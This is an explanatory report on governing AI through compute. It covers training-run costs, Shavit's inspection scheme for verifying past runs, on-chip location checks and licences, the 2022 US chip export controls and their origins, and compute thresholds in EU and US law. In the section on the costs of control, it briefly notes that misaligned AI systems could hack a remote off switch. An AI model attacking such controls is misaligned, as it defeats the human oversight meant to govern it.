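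Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 29,000 of them can draw about 20 megawatts. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a whole site needs roughly twice the power its chips draw. A site with this many chips would therefore need about 40 megawatts, enough to supply some 30,000 American homes.

Using a newer chip would lower these figures, but the project would still be large. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations a second as an H100, so about 12,600 TPUv7s could do the same run in 100 days. Even if each cost twice as much as an H100 and drew twice the power, the total would be about $630 million and 35 megawatts.

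No small group could pay for a run of this size unnoticed, which rules out Yudkowsky's "brain in a box in a basement" as long as advanced AI needs such runs. A large company, however, could now finish one quickly. All of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 could have done it in less than two days, and a single site that Epoch AI lists for June 2025, with the equivalent of 300,000 H100s, could have done it in about ten days. A 40-megawatt site would not stand out either, since about 140 data centres had a capacity of more than 100 megawatts in 2023. A government can easily find out that a company has enough chips for such a run, but it needs records or inspections to learn whether the company has carried one out.

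### What governments can do with compute

Sastry and colleagues use "visibility" to mean knowing who has compute and what they do with it. A government can require cloud companies to verify the identity of large customers and report unusually large jobs. It can also record each AI chip sale in a registry. Some information is available without looking at anyone's data. For example, a cluster that serves customers has constant internet traffic, while one that is training a model mostly reads data stored on site.

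Allocation means influencing who gets compute. Governments already do this when they give academics time on public supercomputers or refuse to let a rival country buy chips. They could also try to change the overall pace of AI progress, either by capping the number of AI chips made each year or by creating a compute reserve, which would buy most of the best chips at market prices and decide how quickly to release them. If AI seemed to be moving too fast for society to adapt, the reserve might let buyers have only half of what they ordered and hold the rest for at least six months.

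A regulator could enforce its rules by ordering cloud companies to cut off a developer that violates them, or to refuse a large job until the developer submits an audit. More speculatively, manufacturers could build limits into the chips themselves.

Sastry and colleagues compare controlling AI chips with controlling uranium. Shulman and Armstrong had thought AI was harder to police than nuclear weapons because computing hardware was everywhere. By 2024 the hardware for leading models had become scarce and specialised, so the comparison looked more hopeful. Enriching uranium and training a large model are both slow and expensive, and both depend on equipment that governments can track. The supply of that equipment is even more concentrated for AI. Each sensitive good that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some parts of the chip supply chain have only one.

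The comparison with uranium is weaker at the border and weaker still once training is over. Chips aren't radioactive, so customs officers can't detect them as they can nuclear material. A chip is also more like a centrifuge than like uranium, because its owner can use it for years on many jobs, and a record of the original sale doesn't show how it was used later. The most serious difference is that a trained model can be copied, while enriched uranium can't. A bomb design is of little use without the fuel, but a stolen model is already the finished product. The history of uranium is a good reason to keep records of chips, but it gives little reassurance about a dangerous model that has already leaked.

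### How an inspector could check past training runs

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a way to check whether the owner of a large stock of chips had broken a rule on training. Chinchilla is a language model from 2022. The rule might limit the size of a run, forbid certain data, or require approval for models that pass a test of dangerous abilities. The scheme works as follows:

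1. At random moments, software built into the chip saves a copy of the model weights in its memory. Weights are the numbers that training adjusts. The chip also computes a short fingerprint of the copy, called a hash, and stores it where the owner can't change it.
2. The owner keeps a transcript of every training run, with its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model.
3. An inspector picks chips at random, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and reads the hashes. The owner must then produce a transcript that accounts for the weights behind each hash.
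4. Governments track new chips from the factory onwards, so that the owner can't hide some of them.

The saved weights are useful evidence because a model has millions or billions of them, and a different training run would almost certainly produce different values. Shavit thinks it would be very hard to fake a training transcript that led to the same weights.

Inspectors would need to see only a sample of the chips. Suppose that a fraction *q* of an owner's chips hold evidence of a forbidden run. The probability that *n* randomly chosen chips all miss it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, so a probability *p* of catching the owner requires

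*n* ≥ ln(1 − *p*) ÷ ln(1 − *q*).

One of Shavit's examples is a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, slightly larger than the one above. Spread over a year, it would keep about 4,000 H100s working at full speed, which is 4% of the chips if the owner has 100,000. If each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average, about 95% of those 4,000 would save at least one in any thirty days, so *q* is about 3.8%. About 60 inspections over the year would then give a 90% chance of catching the run. A run the size of GPT-3's, about 400 times smaller, would take more than 24,000 inspections for the same chance. The scheme therefore suits only very large runs. Its guarantee also applies only once a run reaches twice the limit, which leaves some leeway.

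Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could watch for training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP worldwide, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, or 30 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply a world stock of about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and sales have grown quickly since, so the stock has probably passed 30 million. More compute requires more inspections, but raising the limit to 10²⁶ FLOP would cut the number of inspections about tenfold, so a few dozen inspectors might still be enough.

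The technical problems are harder to solve than staffing. Someone who owns a chip can eventually defeat its built-in protections, so inspectors have to look for physical damage. AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and their software can't reliably distinguish that work from AI training, so some chips would have to be exempt. Repeating a whole training run to check a transcript would take as much computing as the original and wouldn't give exactly the same result. Inspectors need a test that takes less computing and doesn't expose the owner's data. Hundreds of thousands of chips sold by 2023 lacked the security features that some of these steps require. Shavit presented the scheme as a list of problems for researchers to solve and did not claim that it was ready to use.

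### Location checks and other mechanisms on the chip

A location check estimates where a chip is, which would help officials find smuggled chips. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres away. A slow reply proves much less, because the network may be busy. The method can confirm that a chip is near a server in a permitted country, but it can't locate a chip that has stopped answering. It also doesn't show what the chip is computing.

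Other mechanisms would restrict what chips can do. Large training runs need thousands of chips to exchange data constantly, so a manufacturer could sell chips that connect at high speed only to a small, fixed group of others. The buyer could still use them for smaller jobs. A chip could also need a digital licence that the regulator renews, and slow down or stop if the licence expires. The most ambitious proposal is a shared "start switch" that would let a very large run begin only after several parties had approved it with their own cryptographic keys. Some nuclear weapons have locks that work on a similar principle.

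Nvidia set a precedent for restrictions of this kind when it used its chips' built-in software to limit how well some graphics cards could mine cryptocurrency. Restricting AI training against the wishes of a determined government is much harder, and Sastry and colleagues call enforcement through hardware "highly speculative".

| Mechanism | Readiness |
|---|---|
| Serial numbers and cloud billing records | In use |
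| Remote attestation, in which a chip proves to a distant computer what built-in software it is running | In use on some data-centre chips, mainly for security |
| Location checks by response time | Early stage: in December 2025 Nvidia described optional software for its newer chips |
| Weight snapshots with training transcripts | A research design, with some parts tested on small models |
| Chips with limited high-speed connections | An idea: no such AI chips existed in early 2024 |
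| Licences that expire | An idea that could use existing cryptography |
| Shared start switch | An idea |

Existing mechanisms identify chips or check their software. Mechanisms that could stop a forbidden training run are still ideas, and even a finished design would take years to reach most of the chips in use.

### What control would cost

Sastry and colleagues warn that monitoring computation can expose a great deal about people, who do much of their work and private life on computers. It can also expose companies' secrets. A regulator that collected reports on every large training run would know which developers were ahead and roughly what it would take to catch up, so foreign spies would have a strong motive to break into its files. A leak could speed up the race between developers, which the reports were meant to ease.

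A cap on chip production would raise prices, hurting most those who already struggle to afford compute. It would also discourage investment in new factories, which would take years to build if a government later changed its mind. Identity checks for cloud customers might affect only a few companies at first, but a fixed limit would affect more of the industry as ordinary projects grew.

Concentrated power is the hardest of these problems to fix because it comes from the same feature that makes compute governance work. If a few officials can decide who gets compute, they can favour their friends, protect established companies or help an authoritarian government suppress its opponents. A remote off switch could also be hacked, and Sastry and colleagues include misaligned AI systems among the possible attackers.

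They propose safeguards including yearly reviews of the rules, review by the courts, and limits on what regulators may ask for. They would also reserve controls on compute for harms too large for anyone to compensate the victims. Their main safeguard is to exempt small-scale computing. By their estimate, data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so strict rules on them need not affect home computers. The exemption would also cover anyone running a stolen model on a few ordinary machines.

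## What did the October 2022 export controls do, and why were they adopted?

On 7 October 2022 the United States cut China off from the best AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs American export controls, set out the terms in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). Formally, the rule only requires sellers to apply for a licence, but the bureau announced that it would presume against granting one, so the rule works as a ban for most Chinese buyers. The new controls covered the whole country, while earlier ones had mostly targeted China's military and particular companies.

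### Chips and supercomputers

A chip falls under the rule if it reaches two limits at once. One limit is on computing speed, which the bureau scores by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by the length adjusts for chips performing more operations per second on shorter numbers. The limit is 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Nvidia's H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 16,000.

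The other limit covers chips that can exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data a second with other chips, not counting transfers to and from memory. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) explained in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* (2022) that chips that train large models need fast connections to each other, while a chip in a games console works alone. China could therefore go on buying fast chips for single computers. But very fast chips with connections just below the limit also stayed legal, and Nvidia soon redesigned its best chips this way for Chinese customers.

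The limits were fixed numbers. Allen understood that the administration meant to leave them unchanged while chips elsewhere improved, so that China would fall further behind every year.

The controls depended more on where the chips were going than on who owned them. An American company couldn't send them to its own data centre in China, but a Chinese company could still buy them for a data centre in India, and Allen worried that it might order more than it needed and smuggle the rest into China. Chinese developers could also rent computing power abroad. Rasser and Wolf (2022) pointed out in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* that neither the United States nor its allies prohibited this unless the provider knew the work was for weapons of mass destruction.

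A separate part of the rule covers supercomputers, which it defines as systems that can perform 10¹⁷ operations a second on 64-bit numbers, or twice as many on 32-bit numbers, within 41,600 cubic feet (a floor of 6,400 square feet and a height of 6.5 feet). Sellers need a licence even for much weaker chips, including ordinary processors, if they know the chips will go into such a machine in China. The bureau also tightened the restrictions on 28 Chinese organisations that it had blacklisted between 2015 and 2021, including seven national supercomputing centres, several chip designers, and AI companies such as SenseTime and Megvii.

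### Factories, machines and engineers

The rule requires a licence to send any of eleven types of chipmaking machine anywhere in China. All eleven lay down very thin layers of material, mostly metals, on a wafer. In CNAS's *A Conversation with Under Secretary of Commerce Alan F. Estevez* (2022), Estevez, who ran the bureau, said the rule covered these machines because only American firms made them. The list includes no lithography machines. The Netherlands was already keeping ASML's most advanced lithography machines from China, but it had not agreed to restrict older ones.

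A seller also needs a licence for any American product, however ordinary, if the seller knows that it will help a factory in China to make advanced chips. The bureau counts these as advanced:

- processors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, or with three-dimensional transistors
- working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or below
- flash storage with 128 layers or more

SMIC had started mass production at 14 nanometres only that year, eight years after Intel. Allen concluded that the United States was trying to put SMIC's 14-nanometre line out of business. This aim was new, since American policy had long been to keep China about two generations behind without pushing it back. The bureau gave easier terms to companies from friendly countries that owned factories in China, such as the South Korean memory makers, and would consider their applications case by case.

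The rule applied to people too, which by Estevez's account surprised many in the industry. Chipmaking machines need constant repair and adjustment, often by the manufacturer's own engineers. American citizens and companies needed a licence to service a machine at an advanced Chinese factory, or arrange a delivery there, even if the goods had no American content. The Bureau of Industry and Security relied on an existing power to stop Americans from supporting work on weapons of mass destruction. It reasoned that advanced chips could contribute to such weapons, and that China's policy of merging civilian and military technology made it hard to tell which chips would.

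Estevez said he hadn't been trying to catch "the billing clerk" and didn't know how many Americans had to leave their jobs. Rasser and Wolf expected the restriction on people to do more damage than its length in the rule suggested, because it affected production lines that were already running. The restriction did not stop Japanese or Dutch engineers from doing the same work for non-American companies.

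### Goods made outside the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes them in Taiwan, so a rule about goods leaving the United States would not have covered them. The bureau instead used the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export law to a product made abroad if the product, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, comes directly from certain American technology or software. Every chip factory uses some American equipment, so a Taiwanese factory needs an American licence to supply China with any chip above the limits, even if a Chinese company designed it.

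In 2019 the Trump administration blacklisted Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, but this had little effect because suppliers argued that goods that had never been in the United States were not American exports. In 2020 the administration applied the foreign direct product rule to Huawei, and TSMC had to stop supplying the company. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) explained that even this rule would work only as long as China couldn't make advanced chips itself. A lasting ban on chips therefore also needed limits on chipmaking equipment.

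### Why the rule covered chips and equipment together

Allen saw the rule as an attack on four chokepoints at once. Each one closed off a way around the one before:

| Chokepoint | What China could try | How the rule blocks it |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Buy the best chips from Nvidia or AMD | Sellers need a licence for chips above both limits |
| Chip design software | Design its own chips and have a foreign factory make them | Foreign factories need a licence to make such chips for China |
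| Chipmaking equipment | Make the chips in Chinese factories | The factories lose American machines, spare parts and engineers |
| Parts for that equipment | Build its own machines | Chinese equipment makers lose American parts |

Flynn had opposed a broad ban on chips in 2020 because it would help Chinese chip designers. Critics made the same argument in September 2022, after Nvidia revealed that it needed licences to sell its two best chips to China. Allen thought their reasoning was sound for a ban on chips alone. With equipment controls also in place, Chinese designers might gain customers but would struggle to find a factory that could make competitive chips for them.

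The rule still departed from Flynn's advice to keep selling chips to harmless customers, because the administration had given up on distinguishing them from dangerous ones. In 2015 the United States had stopped Intel from selling its Xeon processors to a Chinese military university, but according to Allen, the university bought them through shell companies and kept building supercomputers. Flynn's example of the TaihuLight suggested that the restrictions on Xeons had pushed China to develop its own processor. Both can be true, because buyers may evade a ban on chips, and where they can't, the ban may create a competitor. Neither case is a good argument for restricting chips without also restricting the equipment used to make them.

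Flynn's plan also depended on Japan and the Netherlands, but neither had agreed to join when the rule came out. Rasser and Wolf thought the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron and the Dutch firm ASM International could make substitutes for the American machines within months. Estevez called the rule a "down payment" that would show allies the United States was willing to accept losses of its own. By the end of January 2023, both governments had agreed to join.

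### How the White House reached the decision

The best account of the decision is The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than two dozen current and former officials, many of them anonymous. It traces the plan to people who had recommended such controls before they entered the government. Chris McGuire, who had led research for the National Security Commission on AI, recalled, "We realized we had a chokepoint in the semiconductor supply chain." McGuire said the Trump administration then showed that the government had the legal tools to use it.

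By 2021 McGuire was working in the Biden administration, along with Jason Matheny, Saif Khan, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had all come from CSET. Before it took office, the administration had told its staff to start on controls for chipmaking equipment. The officials therefore began where Flynn had advised, then extended the plan to AI chips.

Several former officials described Chhabra as a main architect of the policy. Brookings' *Global China* (2022), the record of a public event held a week before the rule, lists him as senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. His role was to get the Commerce, Defense, Energy and State departments to agree. Khan helped design the controls. Matheny held a senior post in the White House science office, but The Wire China does not credit him with any particular decision.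 He left in mid-2022 to run the RAND Corporation, a large research institute. Estevez was responsible for issuing and enforcing the rule.

They had the support of Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser. President Biden told them to keep the controls narrow, using phrases like "use a scalpel", though he said to "go for the jugular" in economic and technological competition with China in general. He approved the controls by early 2022.

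The administration tried the method on Russia first. At a Christmas party in 2021, with Russian troops gathering at the Ukrainian border, Sullivan asked why they wouldn't do to Russia what they were planning to do to China. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States used the foreign direct product rule against it.

The National Security Commission on AI had recommended a lead of at least two generations in chips. Sullivan announced the change of policy in a speech on 16 September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He also said the measures against Russia had shown that export controls could be more than a precaution, because they could weaken an opponent's forces over time.

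The timing had several causes. Nvidia was about to start full production of the H100, and officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy it. Talks with Japan and the Netherlands were going slowly. In August 2022 China held missile tests and large military exercises around Taiwan in response to a visit there by Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House. One former official said the exercises made the rule seem more urgent, though it was not a response to them. The administration told Nvidia about the new licence requirements in August too.

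One argument for waiting was that China might need foreign chips even more in a few years, because the compute used for the largest models was doubling about every ten months. A threat to withhold chips would then carry more weight. Rasser and Wolf answered that researchers had strong reasons to find methods that needed less compute, and that nobody could forecast China's progress well enough to pick the best moment. If they were right, withholding chips could become less effective before anyone tried it.

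### How people worried about AI risk read the rule

The rule came out almost eight weeks before ChatGPT, so the public attention ChatGPT drew can't have caused it. The rule showed that a government could cut a rival off from the best AI chips and was willing to, even though Nvidia got 21% of its revenue from China that year. Fischer and colleagues had left that question open in 2021. But the rule placed no duties on American developers, who could still train a model of any size without testing it for dangerous abilities. Nobody yet knew whether a government would use control over chips to make its own country's AI safer.

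A week after the rule, Stephen Clare asked what it meant for the risk of human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He was writing on the forum of effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good and that has supported much of the work on AI safety. Clare, under the name poppinfresh (2022), in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, had three main uncertainties:

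- **AI progress:** the controls might hold China back for years or for decades, and in the long run they might lead it to build a powerful AI industry entirely separate from the American one.
- **War:** countries that trade less have less to lose from fighting. On the other hand, the moment when one power overtakes another may be especially dangerous, and the controls could delay it.
- **Cooperation:** tension over chips might make it harder to work together on climate change or pandemics.

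Clare was surprised by how strong the measures were and how little anyone had discussed their wider effects. His surprise suggests that even though some of the officials had links to the field, most people in it weren't expecting the rule.

The replies were divided. Wei Dai, who had long written about AI risk, was impressed that someone had worked out how to have the most effect on Chinese AI with the least damage elsewhere, and contrasted this with American policy on COVID and energy. Geoffrey Miller, who had taught online classes at a Chinese university, thought the rule would signal to China that it was in an arms race and encourage it to invest even more in AI.

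Another commenter, aogara, expected the controls to slow Chinese AI by a few years but saw a drawback in using them so early. While China still bought American chips, the United States could threaten to withhold them to win agreement on safety standards. Once it had cut off the supply, it had less leverage. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use chips to support an international agreement, though it matters less if the United States is prepared to resume sales as part of a deal.

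Some doubted that it mattered which country was ahead. Sharmake argued that a misaligned AI would be a disaster whoever built it, so the difference between American and Chinese values was a minor concern. Thomas Kwa replied that the chances of solving alignment depended partly on how many developers were competing, how careful they were and how hostile their governments were to each other.

aogara and a commenter named ofer also discussed which government would make better use of control over AI. aogara preferred an American lead because OpenAI and DeepMind took the risk of extinction seriously and had invested in safety. ofer asked for evidence that the Chinese government cared less than the American one, and cited 2019 principles from a Beijing research institute that called for research on the risks of superintelligence. aogara conceded that the answer was unclear and that China would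 probably be better at implementing compute controls, but doubted that anyone had a way to persuade it to do so.

### Did concern about long-term AI risk shape the rule?

Longtermism is the view that improving the distant future is one of the most important moral priorities of our time. Many longtermists work on AI because they think AI could end that future. In *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023), published in the socialist magazine Jacobin, Jacob Davis argued that longtermists had been "key players" in the decision to restrict chip exports. In a second Jacobin article, *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024), he wrote that the controls gave every sign of being "carefully directed" by CSET, which Open Philanthropy funded.

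Davis's evidence is mainly people's careers and publications. Matheny had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, and had described AI as a neglected threat to human survival. In September 2020 he urged a congressional committee to work with allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Khan published several papers in favour of controls and recommended controls to the Senate in March 2021. Both men then went to work in the White House. Flynn had also worked at the Oxford institute, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had chaired the National Security Commission on AI.

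CSET's influence is hard to dispute. Allen, who worked for a different institute, told The Wire China that CSET and the commission were the two most influential bodies outside government on these questions. Even a critic of Davis's article, commenting on the effective altruism forum under *Linkpost: Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China*, agreed that CSET had made a major contribution. Davis named Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official who co-wrote the article with Rasser, as one of CSET's main advocates of the restrictions. But Wolf joined CSET only in February 2022, around the time Biden approved the plan, so this example does not help Davis's case.

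CSET's influence is also weaker evidence of longtermism than Davis suggested. Matheny is his best example. The same critic considered Schmidt a poor one, arguing that he saw AI much as earlier strategists saw the nuclear bomb, as a dangerous technology that the United States should develop before its rivals. Others replied that Schmidt had spoken publicly about extinction risk and funded organisations linked to effective altruism. But people can support export controls solely because they fear Chinese military AI, without having any view about the distant future.

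The critic also rejected Davis's claim that the controls had devastated supply chains and upset markets, which in effect blamed them for both a shortage and a glut of chips. China had only about a tenth of the chip market, most factories elsewhere had spare capacity, and memory makers were losing money because of an ordinary fall in demand.

The official reasons for the rule were military power and human rights. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that China was using advanced computing to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, to speed up military decisions, and to watch its own citizens. The bureau did not mention losing control of AI. Estevez, who had spent most of his career at the Defense Department, told CNAS that the actions were "purely about national security". Officials don't always publish all their reasons, so they could have been privately concerned about extinction.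 But as aogara had noted in the discussion of Clare's post, the commission's report didn't mention that risk either, although the commission was free to raise it.

Allen wrote that the administration "believes the hype" about how far AI could transform the world, which seemed to bring the two motives closer together. Clare thought the sentiment would sound familiar to people worried about AI risk. Another commenter, Charles He, warned against reading much into it, since almost every large organisation believed AI was the future in some sense, and few meant a technology that could escape human control.

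The suspicion has grown since Buchanan and Chhabra went to work for the AI developer Anthropic, but jobs taken in 2025 are weak evidence about a decision made in 2022. *In Which I Make the Mistake of Fully Covering an Episode* describes how the appointments angered people around President Trump. Buchanan responded to claims about donors' influence on Biden's AI policy in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, saying that in the White House he "answered only to President Biden" and senior staff.

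People also disagree about whether the real aim was military or economic. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan, called the military explanation "a nice lie" and said the controls were about ordinary commercial competition. Ball had no part in the 2022 decision, but Sullivan himself later described the strategy in broad terms, saying on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that it was to "compete like hell" while managing the rivalry closely enough to avoid a war.

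Competition with China is enough to explain why Biden approved the controls. The Trump administration had already restricted Huawei, blacklisted SMIC and pressed the Dutch to hold back ASML's best machines, and both parties in Congress wanted more restrictions. Competition explains less well why the rule focused on AI chips, which few politicians had thought much about at the time. That focus probably owes a good deal to the group from CSET, some of whom had come to the subject through concern about advanced AI. Biden already wanted to compete with China, and they succeeded by offering him a precise way to do it.

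## How do compute thresholds work, and have they held up?

The October 2022 controls placed no duties on American developers. Rules for developers came a year later, and most of them rely on a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Governments use these thresholds to identify the few models they want to know more about, not to withhold chips.

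### Estimating the size of a training run

A developer can estimate the compute for a language model before training starts, from two numbers it has to choose anyway. One is the number of parameters, or weights, in the model. The other is the number of tokens, the words and parts of words in the training text. The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. Predicting the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction takes about four more.

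Meta published both numbers for the largest version of Llama 3.1, a model it released in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens.

1. Parameters times tokens is 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴.
2. Six times that is about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.
3. The threshold in European law is 10²⁵ FLOP, so the model is almost four times over it.
4. The usual American threshold is 10²⁶ FLOP, and the model reaches only 38% of that. Meta would have had to train it on about 41 trillion tokens to cross the line.

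Someone who doesn't know these numbers can estimate compute from the number of chips and the length of the run, as in the earlier H100 example. A cloud company can make this estimate for a customer's run without seeing the customer's data or model.

There was no standard way to measure training compute when Heim and Koessler wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), but they didn't think the details mattered much. The compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year, so a 30% error equaled a little over two months of growth.

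### Why lawmakers chose compute

The compute used to train a model is known in advance, so a regulator can ask about safety while the developer is still planning. Ideally a regulator would single out models by what they can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and the number of users is unknown until it is on the market.

Compute is also a guide to a model's abilities, because larger training runs tend to produce more useful and more dangerous ones. A developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold therefore usually gets a weaker model. Because compute costs money, a high threshold exempts small developers without anyone having to define "small". Renting the chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost hundreds of millions of dollars at the prices used earlier.

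*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) calls thresholds "simple and clean, albeit imprecise". Lawmakers needed a definition that a company could apply to itself, and no measure of danger provided one.

### The first thresholds

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023) on 30 October 2023. It directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers had to describe their training plans, state who held the model's weights and how they were protected, and share the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behaviour. The reporting rules didn't require a model to pass any test. The order used the Defense Production Act as the legal basis for these rules. Fischer and colleagues had found it hard to imagine a government applying that act to AI.

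The order set a much lower threshold, 10²³ operations, for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Under the earlier assumptions for H100s, a run of that size needs 29 chips for 100 days, and renting them costs about $390,000. A university laboratory could do this, so the biological threshold, unlike the main one, could apply to small developers.

A third threshold required owners to report any data centre that could theoretically perform 10²⁰ operations a second for AI training and had fast connections between its machines. That speed takes about 100,000 H100s, enough to finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a month. A developer could still do the same run in 100 days on 29,000 H100s, and then only the model would be over a threshold. But unlike the other thresholds, this one also covered data centres that were only running models.

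All three figures were temporary. The Commerce Department was supposed to set its own and update them regularly, but President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, has lasted longer. If a general-purpose model took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the act presumes that it poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm. The developer must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The developer can try to show that its model doesn't pose this risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new law.

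In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to count compute. Developers can use either the formula above or the method based on chips. The guidelines also list 10²³ FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, a status that brings lighter duties such as documentation. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For Llama 3.1 that would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than the systemic-risk threshold.

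### From California to Congress

California's first attempt was SB 1047, a 2024 bill that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The blogger thezvi, in *Guide to SB 1047*, explained that a model also had to cross a compute threshold, initially 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold could therefore only narrow the bill's coverage, by exempting expensive models trained with less compute. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill that September, partly because he thought smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous as the large ones it covered.

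Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. The codified text on the legal site Counsel Stack defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law covers a developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that threshold. But according to the Carnegie Endowment, most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. These large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and a report on each new model. Developers that cross only the compute threshold have lighter reporting duties.

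The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) recorded how amendments narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They raised the revenue test from $100 million to $500 million, dropped the requirement for independent audits, and removed a power that let the attorney general adjust who counted as a developer. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 followed. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a federal draft largely shares its definitions with the three state laws. All three had been enacted by October 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute published *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

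| Law or proposal | Compute threshold | Other tests | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶; 10²³ for biological models | None | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The Commission can add or exempt models | In force |
| California SB 1047 (2024) | 10²⁶; 3 × 10²⁵ for fine-tuning | Cost above $100 million; $10 million for fine-tuning | Vetoed |
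| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million for most duties | In force |
| New York RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Similar to SB 53 | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending for the heavier duties | Replaced by a revised bill |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | None | Classified tests of hacking ability | Voluntary for developers |

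A 2025 bill in Congress used the same number and would have covered any system that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reported that the Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition, but Congress would have to approve it.

The July draft of the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) also uses a threshold of 10²⁶, again counting reinforcement learning, and then sorts developers by their revenue and AI development spending over the previous three years. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. A "very large" one has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion, and it must also submit to assessment by a licensed outside organisation. The post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies are in the top group. It also points out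 that the lowest group has no revenue test, so it can include a developer with billions from investors but nothing to sell, which an earlier draft would have exempted.

Three stronger proposals were before Congress by early December 2026: a revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them by who would test the models and who could block a release, and gives no compute threshold for any of them. The SAFE AI Act's announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), doesn't give one either. The bills may still use a threshold to define a frontier model, but people in Washington are now arguing about what the government should do with such a model.

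The Trump administration had already tried a different measure. Executive Order 14409, from June 2026, covers models based on how well they can carry out cyberattacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a classified set of tests for this. Under the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to qualify, and participation is voluntary for developers. This approach measures a danger directly, but officials can apply it only once at least an early version of a model exists.

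### Does compute predict risk?

The AI researcher Sara Hooker published the best-known criticism of thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's view that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". Hooker concluded that fixed thresholds were "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

Part of Hooker's evidence was that newer small models often beat older large ones. For example, Llama 3 8B, from 2024, beat Falcon 180B, from 2023. By the formula, Llama used less than a fifth as much training compute. It has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which took roughly 7 × 10²³ FLOP. Falcon has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

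This is good evidence that a fixed number of FLOP produces a more capable model every year. It is weaker evidence against using compute to identify the most capable models at a given time, because the developers with the best methods also tend to have the most chips. Updating the threshold regularly can address the first problem. But compute has also become a poorer guide to ability for three reasons that a new threshold won't fix.

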